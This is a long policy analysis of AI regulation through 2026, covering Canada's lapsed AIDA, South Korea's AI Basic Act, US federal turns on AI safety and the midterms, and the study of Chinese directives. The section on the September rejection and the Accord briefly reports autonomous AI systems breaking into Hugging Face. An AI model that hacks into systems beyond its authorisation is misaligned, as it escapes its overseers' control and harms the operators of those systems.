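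The bill left the definition of high-impact systems to later regulations. Businesses complained that they could not tell what they would have to do, while civil liberties groups objected that one minister would both promote the industry and regulate it. In November 2023 the government proposed new duties for general-purpose models and a list of seven high-impact uses, including hiring, health care and policing. These changes answered some of the criticism but gave the committee more to examine. It was still working through the privacy part of the bill in late 2024.

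On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign and that Parliament would be prorogued until 24 March. Prorogation ends the session, and any government bill that has not passed lapses. The House of Commons can vote in the next session to restore a bill at the stage it had reached. But Mark Carney, who became prime minister on 14 March, called an election on 23 March, the day before that session was due to open. C-27 was therefore not restored, although the House had approved it in principle in April 2023 and neither chamber had ever voted against it.

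Party programmes would at first have misled a forecaster here too. In late 2024 the Conservatives led the polls by about 20 points, so the obvious threat to AIDA was a Conservative victory. A forecaster who knew that the Liberals would win in April 2025 might have expected the bill to return. The Liberal platform for that election was a better guide, because in it the party promised AI infrastructure, training and help for businesses that adopted AI, but did not promise to revive AIDA.

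Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who soon said the country would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Karadeglija (2026), in *Solomon says new federal AI strategy will track impact on jobs*, reports that Solomon missed his own end-of-2025 deadline for an AI strategy. US pressure may have strengthened the case for light rules. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on large technology companies, and Carney dropped the tax within days. But AIDA had lapsed nearly six months earlier, so the dispute can help explain only why the government did not revive it.

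The strategy finally came out on 4 June 2026. According to Karadeglija (2026), in *New federal AI strategy looks to close 'adoption gap,' build public trust*, it aimed to get more Canadians using AI by offering free training and promising new laws on chatbot safety and "surveillance pricing", in which companies use personal data to decide what each customer pays. Experts told BetaKit, in *Canada's AI strategy promises to protect citizens*, that the strategy proposed no new rules on how companies and individuals should use AI. The Conservatives called it "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*.

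Within two weeks the government had introduced two bills, which CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026) describes. C-34, on online safety, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have a plan for users who talk about suicide or violence. C-36, on privacy, would require organisations to be open about automated systems that make significant decisions about people. A new regulator could fine companies up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, the same limits as for AIDA's worst offences.

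AIDA would have covered high-impact systems in general, but these bills mostly deal with children, personal data and particular products. C-36 is the third attempt to update Canada's privacy law for businesses, and officials expect to need 18 months to set up the regulator, according to CityNews' *Ottawa's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026). If both bills became law in January 2027, the regulator would start work around July 2028, about 15 months before the next scheduled federal election.

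### South Korea's AI Basic Act

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024 and lifted it within hours, after the National Assembly voted against it. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, which suspended him from office. On 26 December it passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to one. The next day it impeached the acting president, Han Duck-soo.

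The vote was possible because the Assembly had already combined 19 AI bills from both main parties into one, which its science committee had approved a week before martial law. Yoon's government wanted an AI law to support the industry, and the opposition Democratic Party, which controlled the Assembly, also wanted one. A forecaster who looked only at the parties' aims would have expected the bill to pass, though someone following the news that December could easily have expected all ordinary lawmaking to stop.

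An acting president could still have vetoed the law, as Han had done with six other bills on 19 December. His replacement, Choi Sang-mok, did not veto it, and the government formally published it on 21 January 2025. It took effect on 22 January 2026. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidency in June, 21 months before the next election was due.

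Much of the act promotes the industry. It requires a national AI plan every three years and supports data centres, training data and small companies. It also gives a basis in statute to South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which the British institute still lacks. The main duties on companies depend on the kind of AI:

| Kind of AI | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | Tell users they are dealing with AI, and label what it produces |
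| High-impact AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending | Manage risks, provide human oversight and explain results where possible |
| Models above a computing threshold | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and monitor safety incidents |
| Large foreign providers without a Korean office | Appoint a representative in South Korea |

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. That is tiny beside the Canadian penalties and would hardly trouble a frontier developer.

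The act left the computing threshold and many other details to a presidential decree, so Lee's government decided how strict the law would be. It chose 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order, and added further conditions. When the law took effect, officials said no existing model met all the criteria. They also promised not to fine anyone for at least a year, and to investigate companies during that time only in exceptional cases, such as a death.

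South Korea's AI law started on time but with its fines suspended, which gave companies more time without reopening a text that almost the whole Assembly had supported. Lee had campaigned on making the country one of the world's top three AI powers, with 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) of public and private investment. A forecaster relying only on that programme would have predicted softer rules and perhaps a delay, and a Democratic legislator did propose postponing companies' duties for three years.

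Startups complained that the government was still taking comments on the details a month before the start date, and that the boundaries of "high-impact" AI remained unclear. Civil society groups thought the law too weak. It bans no uses of AI, exempts systems used only for defence or national security, and gives few rights to people whom an AI system harms. The suspension of fines could end as early as January 2027. If the government extends it, the law will remain in force, but breaking large parts of it will still carry no penalty.

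### When unfinished bills die

South Korea passed an AI law on its second attempt. An earlier bill cleared a subcommittee in February 2023 but lapsed in May 2024, when the Assembly's term ended. In Britain that same month, the House of Lords passed a private member's bill to create an AI regulator. It lapsed two weeks later because the session ended ahead of the general election, leaving no time for it to pass the Commons.

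Each country has different rules about when a bill dies.

| Country | What ends an unfinished bill | Can legislators rescue it? | Next fixed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The end of a session, or an election | The Commons can carry a government bill into the next session, but not past an election | Election by August 2029 |
| Canada | Prorogation, or an election | The Commons can restore a government bill after prorogation, but not after an election | Election in October 2029 |
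| South Korea | The end of the Assembly's four-year term | No | May 2028 |
| United States | The end of a two-year Congress | No | 3 January 2027 |

A British or Canadian prime minister can also bring the deadline forward by ending a session or calling an election early. Trudeau did so for reasons unrelated to AI.

A lapse is easy to overlook in a forecast because a bill can lapse without anyone opposing it. In Canada the lapse had the same effect as a defeat because the next government did not try again. In South Korea legislators introduced new AI bills soon after the old one lapsed and passed a law seven months later. A forecaster should ask both whether a bill can pass before the deadline and whether anyone with power would bring it back if it lapsed.

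The next deadline is in the United States, where every bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse, including the AI OVERWATCH Act on chip exports. Supporters of the Act can reintroduce it in the new Congress, but it would have to go through committee again.

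## Policy changes without a change of leader in the United States and China

To judge whether an election caused the policy change that followed it, a forecaster needs to know how often policy in the same area changes when the leader stays the same. The United States and China provide that comparison, because Donald Trump has been president since January 2025 and Xi Jinping has led China since 2012. AI policy has changed considerably under both leaders. In the United States, however, official statements about AI safety have changed far more than the law has.

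### The Trump administration's turns on AI safety

In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". By December 2026, the same administration had agreed to warn China about AI accidents, persuaded six companies to promise outside audits, and told AI developers to report incidents. It had also rejected new guardrails in between. The table gives the best-supported cause for each policy change.

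| Date (2026) | Turn | Form | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Officials reconsider Vance's position | Internal debate | More capable models |
| Mid-September | Trump rejects guardrails | Public statements | Competition with China |
| 25 September | US–China AI dialogue | Agreement between leaders | Diplomacy |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | Security incidents |
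| October | Super Intelligence Force | Presidential task force | Security incidents, competition with China |
| November | Trump says he doesn't mind guardrails | Interview | Midterm results |

The evidence for the spring turn is mostly about timing. Platformer linked the officials' second thoughts to a new frontier model. Those second thoughts came months before the summer's best-known security incidents and the midterm elections. In July, Axios' *First look* reported that Vance had read *AI 2027* and described the administration as having "just" come around to the idea of AI safety. *AI 2027* had been public for about a year by the spring, so it can't explain why officials changed their minds when they did.

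A change of advisers is a weaker explanation. David Sacks had left his White House role by October, but he still advises the president on AI, as does Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

The spring policy change may also have influenced the 2026 executive order that revived some tasks from Biden's order but left oversight of frontier models voluntary.

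### The September rejection and the Accord

Alarming events do not reliably lead to new rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models, and more incidents followed. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were asking for government guardrails, but Trump said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). He usually argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage, and that federal law enforcement could deal with people who misused AI.

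About two weeks later, on 29 September, he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is one page long. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the four things it asks of each company:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
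- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The wording of the text suggests that the hacking incidents were a cause. The controls must ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems unintentionally, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. That promise is unusually specific for a one-page statement of principles, and it closely matches what had gone wrong that summer. Pressure from voters may also have contributed. AFP reported that they were pressing lawmakers to curb or slow AI, although their main fears were about jobs and social upheaval, which the four measures do not address.

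Trump could reject guardrails and sign the Accord two weeks later because it placed no obligations on the government. He praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI also signed. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The Accord sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called Trump unserious about the risks. The Accord does include a statement that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

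The companies met administration officials on 3 December and set dates for the promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for their controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting by the same date. A forecaster can check most of this within two months. It is easy to observe whether a company has hired an auditor, but that shows little about what the auditor may examine or publish.

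A public promise can gain some legal force even if the document containing it has none. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has brought cases against firms that broke their own published privacy policies. A company that advertised its compliance with the Accord while ignoring it might face a similar case, if the commission's leaders wanted to bring one.

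### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and AFP notes he has no background in the technology industry. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and the director of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

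The Force has 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend federal action, so its report should arrive in the first half of February 2027. It will also examine how companies report AI-related breaches and how agencies could respond better with their existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

By mid-October the Force had told AI developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). About 21 months after Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty, his own task force was asking for overlapping information without an equivalent legal basis.

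Incidents explain the demand for reports, but Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Force's main purpose was to keep the United States ahead. Trump had insisted on this, he said, because "the risk of not being first is high". A task force with both aims could recommend stricter testing or conclude that testing takes too much time, so its creation alone is poor evidence for either outcome.

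### Statements since the midterms

The November turn is the easiest of these to attribute to an election. Days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trump told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails, and Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) treated this as a change of tone. Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*, a fuller Bulgarian version of the Reuters story, adds that he was willing to work with Democrats. However, he named no measure he would support, and he did not want regulation to leave the United States a distant second to China.

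The timing fits, and a president who needs Democratic votes has a reason to sound flexible. But Trump also had a reason to reassure investors about growth. On 5 November the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025, partly because investors expected Democrats to tighten regulation and slow the building of data centres. Around the same time, according to MeriTalk, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". In an NBC exit poll that MeriTalk cites, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, so if Trump was responding to public opinion, his own party's voters were pushing him less hard than Democrats were.

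A run of technical failures in email, banking and air travel also raised concern that month. Clayton said on 17 November that officials had investigated and found no link between the failures (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). According to Giella, Trump had promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Trump has not said whether that would apply to an AI safety bill with Republican support.

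EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that two days after Clayton's statement, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could control AI. Within about ten days, he had seemed both to accept and to reject guardrails.

These statements conflict less in what they would require of American companies than in tone. Trump has repeatedly accepted controls that companies impose on themselves and resisted anything he thinks would slow them relative to China. By early December 2026, his administration had not turned any of the year's safety promises into a binding federal duty on frontier developers. A forecaster would have recorded several reversals in speeches since Paris, but none in binding duties on developers since January 2025.

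Whether US AI policy has legal force is partly the president's choice. Chip export controls changed seven times between April 2025 and November 2026, and those changes had legal effect because a statute lets the executive branch write the rules. Biden also found a contested legal basis for mandatory safety reports, which Trump could try to use again without waiting for an election.

### The US–China AI dialogue

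The dialogue with China followed the diplomatic calendar more closely than events in AI. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The two governments announced the dialogue on 25 September, after the second meeting. Leaders who meet three times in a year need something to agree on each time, and agreeing to talk is easier than making a concession on chips or tariffs.

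HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports remarks that the Treasury Secretary made on 10 November. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Trump agreed to the channel in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, so the summer's incidents may have helped to shape it even if the summit set the date.

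Reports of the Shenzhen meeting disagree about whether the two leaders went further. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasises their differences. Both could be right, since a president can oppose global rules and still accept a bilateral understanding. But the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying only that the countries "should" coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. Beijing would have had strong reason to announce a firm agreement, so forecasters should treat the minimum guardrails as unconfirmed.

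The state-run *Global Times* also quoted Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, who said the midterms had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. That matches what Trump did in Shenzhen, although his administration had tightened chip controls three days earlier. Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, told Xi that the two countries would avoid trouble "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

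### How a study classifies Chinese directives

Chinese policy is harder to follow from speeches, since officials rarely announce that they are abandoning a policy. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) tries to measure changes from government documents instead. It compares two directives, each a paragraph from a document, to determine whether they govern the same policy and, if so, how the later one affects the earlier one.

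| Label | Effect of the later directive | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Continues the policy | Xuzhou reissues its 2012 notice on work-injury benefits for 2016 |
| Expansion | Adds coverage, money or obligations, or makes rules stricter | A 2004 notice adds staffing standards to a 2003 policy on village water supply |
| Restriction | Reduces coverage, or relaxes obligations | Guangdong exempts named steel mills from an electricity-pricing policy |
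| Reversal | Cancels the policy or a material part of it | Lüliang repeals its 2020 guidance on stock-market listings |
| Irrelevant | Concerns a different policy | Two cities regulate their own gas systems |

Asking about the policy first matters because a government can reverse a policy while presenting the change as a different subject. China adopted its Zero-COVID restrictions in 2020 as epidemic control, but when it lifted them in December 2022, it described the change in terms of economic growth and social stability. A coder who compared only the wording of the two documents might decide that they were unrelated.

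Chang and colleagues trained an open-weight language model on 1,000 pairs labelled by experts. The model matched the expert label in just under two-thirds of the pairs. After a correction for chance agreement, it agreed with the expert labels about as well as two experts agreed with each other. Reversals were the easiest change to recognise because the text often contains a word such as "repeal". Expansions and restrictions were much harder. In 20 pairs where both experts chose consistency, expansion or restriction, they chose the same one only seven times.

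### Comparing Hu and Xi

Chang and colleagues then ran the model on pairs of AI-related directives from 1980 to 2024. Nearly all the pairs date from the eras of Xi and his predecessor, Hu Jintao. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Hu era, 2003–2012 | Xi era, 2013–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs examined | 716 | 65,311 |
| Pairs about the same policy | 174 | 4,360 |
| Expansions | 36 | 1,147 |
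| Restrictions | 10 | 86 |
| Reversals | 0 | 18 |
| Expansions as a share of all pairs | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Expansions as a share of same-policy pairs | 21% | 26% |

Whether AI policy expanded more often under Xi depends on the measure used. The number of expansions rose 32-fold, but the number of pairs rose 91-fold, so expansions fell as a share of all pairs. They rose as a share of the pairs that concerned the same policy.

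Neither denominator is the number of documents, and the number of pairs can grow much faster. Comparing every document with every other gives 45 pairs for 10 documents and 190 for 20. Chang and colleagues compare only selected pairs, which limits this effect, but an agency that issues many documents can still dominate the totals. Jilin province supplies 17,112 pairs, more than a quarter of the provincial total, and only 0.5% of them show any change. Comparing how often two leaders changed policy would require knowing how many AI documents each government issued and how many separate policies those documents covered.

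The share of provincial documents also changed, from 72% of the pairs under Hu to 95% under Xi, and provinces mostly carry out policy that Beijing has already set. Among central-government documents, expansions were 7.6% of pairs in both eras, but the Hu figure comes from only about 15 expansions, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

The fact that all 18 reversals happened under Xi is very weak evidence that reversals were more common under him than under Hu. If they had been equally common among same-policy pairs under Hu, his 174 pairs would have contained about 0.7 reversals (174 × 18 ÷ 4,360), and the chance of finding none would have been roughly 50%. The model also makes mistakes, and an error rate of one false reversal per 5,000 pairs would produce 13 false reversals in the Xi era.

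Chang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI policy has not followed the steady tightening "often portrayed in Western media". Their labels can't fully support that claim, because a new subsidy and a stricter safety duty both count as expansions. Some of the 1,147 expansions may be the tightening they doubt. The counts do show something narrower that matters for AI scenarios, which is that policy changed many times under a single leader, mostly by extending what already existed. Of the 1,251 changes identified by the model, 92% were expansions.

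### China's AI rules since 2023

The main national rules of this period also came without a change of leader.

| In force from | Rule | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Deep synthesis provisions | Labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video |
| August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | Control of content, and security assessments for influential public services |
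| September 2025 | Labelling measures | Visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Support for AI research, and better monitoring of AI risks |
| July 2026 | Rules on human-like AI services | Safeguards for people who use chatbots with human-like personalities |

From the list alone, the direction of policy looks steady. Each rule adds duties or extends supervision to a new kind of service, and most focus on what the public sees and hears. Unlike Biden's order and the South Korean decree, none sets a computing threshold for frontier models.

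In April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft generative AI measures that would have made companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data. Companies and legal scholars objected. The final version, published three months later, required companies only to take effective steps to improve the data, and it exempted systems that they do not offer to the public. This was a substantial retreat under the same leader. A comparison of final documents would miss it because the draft never took effect.

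China's plans for a general AI law have stalled, as Britain's have. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. China has no election or opposition that could have stopped the bill, but a forecaster who trusted the published plans would still have been wrong.

### Succession at the 2027 Party congress

Xi has not publicly named a successor. He will be 74 when the Communist Party holds its congress in 2027, and no formal rule requires him to leave. The legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and the more powerful post of general secretary never had a term limit. Leaders aged 68 or over had by custom retired at party congresses, but Xi stayed on in 2022, when he was 69.

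Past successions give some idea of the signs that might precede a handover. Hu joined the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, ten years before he became general secretary, and Xi five years before. Xi also became a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces two years before he took over. The youngest member appointed to the Standing Committee in 2022, Ding Xuexiang, will be 65 at the next congress, in 2027. If a much younger official joined the committee then, that would suggest a handover in 2032. If nobody does, Xi may be planning to stay longer, or may not want a rival.

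Xi could also leave office unexpectedly. In rich countries, roughly 2–3% of men in their early seventies die each year, or about 5% over the two years to January 2029. The risk is probably lower for someone with a national leader's medical care, but it is still high enough that a scenario author shouldn't treat Xi's remaining in office as certain, especially because China has no recent experience of replacing a leader who had not prepared a successor.

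Even if Xi stays, the congress will replace many of the officials below him, and new ministers will follow in March 2028. Some of them will write or enforce AI rules, so many of the people who run China's AI policy can change even in a scenario where Xi remains leader.

### Whether one-party rule makes AI policy predictable

There is a good argument for assuming that China's AI policy will stay stable while Xi remains in power. He has been in power for 14 years, his government publishes long-term plans, and most of the changes that Chang and colleagues found extend earlier policy. No Chinese opposition party is promising to repeal his AI rules. The assumption works well for the broad aims of Chinese policy, such as leading in AI, depending less on American chips and controlling what AI systems tell the public.

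Knowing who holds power is a poor guide to particular decisions. In October 2022 a party congress gave Xi a third term while he was still defending Zero-COVID. About six weeks after the congress closed, following street protests and amid a weak economy, his government abandoned the policy's main controls. Someone who forecast Chinese health policy only from who held power would have been most confident just before its biggest reversal. Beijing's decisions on American AI chips have also shifted. It told companies to avoid the H20 in 2025, then in 2026 let them buy limited numbers of the more powerful H200.

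China's reversals are hard to predict because the arguments before them mostly happen in private. A change can take effect within days, and outsiders may learn of it from a line in a list of repealed documents. Trump's changes of mind, by contrast, were public and frequent, and most had no legal effect on AI developers. A scenario that keeps Xi in office until 2030 should still allow for a sudden change in policy, for example on foreign inspection of Chinese data centres, perhaps with no public debate beforehand.

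## The 2026 US midterm elections and the contest over state AI laws

By the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, the White House and its allies in Congress had been trying for about 18 months to stop states from regulating AI companies, but they had not passed a statute to do so. Democrats then won both chambers, and most of them want strong state laws to survive any federal one.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

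The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill. The bill was exempt from the filibuster, so the moratorium needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn announced a compromise with fellow senator Ted Cruz but abandoned it less than 24 hours later, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

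Trump then acted without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of the money in a federal broadband programme. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress to enact a "minimally burdensome national standard".

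The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the group made the same objection in July, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. EPIC is probably right, because neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute or a binding agency rule.

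Federal pressure may still have helped weaken or block state AI legislation. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing the state, before any court had ruled. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans. The White House called his bill "unfixable" in a February letter, and it died in the state senate after clearing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Neither case proves that federal pressure was decisive, and Colorado had already postponed its act once. The dispute did not stop Fiefia from beating a sitting Republican senator by 69.5% to 30.5% in a June primary.

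Three large states passed laws on frontier models during the same period. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, about a week after Trump's order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. California's law requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and the other two states copied it, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Illinois added independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* describes as the main difference between the Illinois bill and the others.

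### The result

Democrats have won 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. The 260th seat came on 3 December, when a recount in Minnesota confirmed a Democratic win by just over 300 votes. Louisiana will hold runoffs for the last two House seats on 12 December because no candidate won a majority in November. Republicans are the favourites in both. Earlier reports, such as WilmerHale's count of 256 House and 55 Senate seats, gave lower totals because states were still counting.

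Democrats won 260 House seats, a total they last held in 1993. *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported a gain of 45 seats from where the party stood on election day, and the Minnesota recount raised that to 46. By the morning after the election, Democrats had also taken Senate seats from Republicans in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

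The size of the victory surprised people on both sides. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), by Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI newsletter Transformer, says it was more than almost anyone had predicted. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* says the House result exceeded Democrats' expectations. Neither quotes the final forecasts or prediction-market prices, so they don't show whether forecasters had given such a result a 2% chance or a 20% chance.

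The size of a Senate majority matters for AI bills. With 56 seats, Democrats need four Republicans to end a filibuster, whereas with 51 they would need nine. A forecast that Democrats would win the Senate would have been correct in either case, but it would have missed a large part of what the election changed.

### Data centres and the reasons people voted

Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises a Platformer column, gave an earlier count of 38 or more jurisdictions.

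Ohio alone passed 21 of the measures, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Some ban data centres or suspend new construction, while others only require official approval or change zoning rules. The 40 measures are therefore evidence that opposition to data centres did well wherever it was on the ballot, but not that 40 places have stopped building them.

AI's apparent importance to voters varies widely with the poll question. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But in a *New York Times*/Siena poll in October, less than 1% called them the most important issue, and Gallup found that voters ranked them tenth out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

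Both results can be true. A voter can name prices, corruption and AI as major factors, and would usually have voted the same way without AI. To show that AI decided the election, pollsters would have to find people who voted for Democrats because of AI and would otherwise have voted Republican or stayed at home. CBS News' exit polls point to the economy, since people who thought it was in bad shape mostly voted for Democrats.

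AI may have made a difference in some races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers", and in Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. But Democrats won in many conservative states that night, so it is hard to separate the effect of data centres from the national swing. Hashim, who favours stronger AI laws, concludes that AI didn't decide most people's votes.

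Politicians may still act as though it did. Newsroom America quotes Representative Greg Casar, the leader of the House progressives, who called the results an "early tremor" of a larger upheaval over AI. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry, lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear such funds less as a result, though one loss in a landslide is weak evidence that their spending is ineffective.

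### How many Republican votes Democrats need

The table assumes that every member votes, that Democrats stay united and that Republicans win both Louisiana runoffs.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None, with 42 votes to spare |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 175 |
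| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |

If Democrats won both runoffs, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto. Each Democrat who votes against a bill adds one to the number of Republicans needed, so five Democratic defectors in the Senate would raise the number needed there from four to nine.

Before the 2026 midterms, Republicans needed at least seven Senate Democrats to pass a national AI framework, according to a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Since the election, Democrats need four Senate Republicans to pass one.

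The filibuster will probably matter less than the veto. If Trump supports an AI bill, Democrats should easily find the four Republican senators they need to reach 60 votes. If he vetoes it, they need a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate and about a sixth of those in the House to override him, and abolishing the filibuster would not reduce either number. The 60-vote threshold matters most for a bill that Trump would sign reluctantly but that most Republican senators dislike.

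From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to call hearings, demand documents and issue subpoenas without Republican votes. Senior House Democrats have told five leading AI developers that they want to hear about any safety or misalignment incident within two days of its discovery, according to the National Law Review. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) adds that Congress can use its control of spending against agencies, but that the election does not cancel Trump's executive orders, his task force on state laws or his rules on federal AI purchases.

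### The main bills

Crowell & Moring's survey of pending legislation shows how widely the proposals differ.

| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, and allow emergency orders against dangerous models |
| Cantwell framework | Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Set enforceable safety standards and require audits before release |
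| CLAIM Act draft | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Make developers liable for some harm their AI causes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and let the government order it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Bar superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists |
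| No Harm Data Centers Act | Greg Landsman (Democrat) | Make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these and has the broadest support. Its first six sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes three tiers of duties. Each company must meet the duties of its own tier and those of the tiers below it.

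| Developer | Which companies | Additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly outside audit, and report catastrophic risks, including from models used only inside the company |
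| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Retain a government-licensed verifier that assesses risks continuously and can see unredacted records |

The revenue and spending tests cover the previous 36 months. The computing threshold is the one from Biden's order, which was revoked nearly two years ago.

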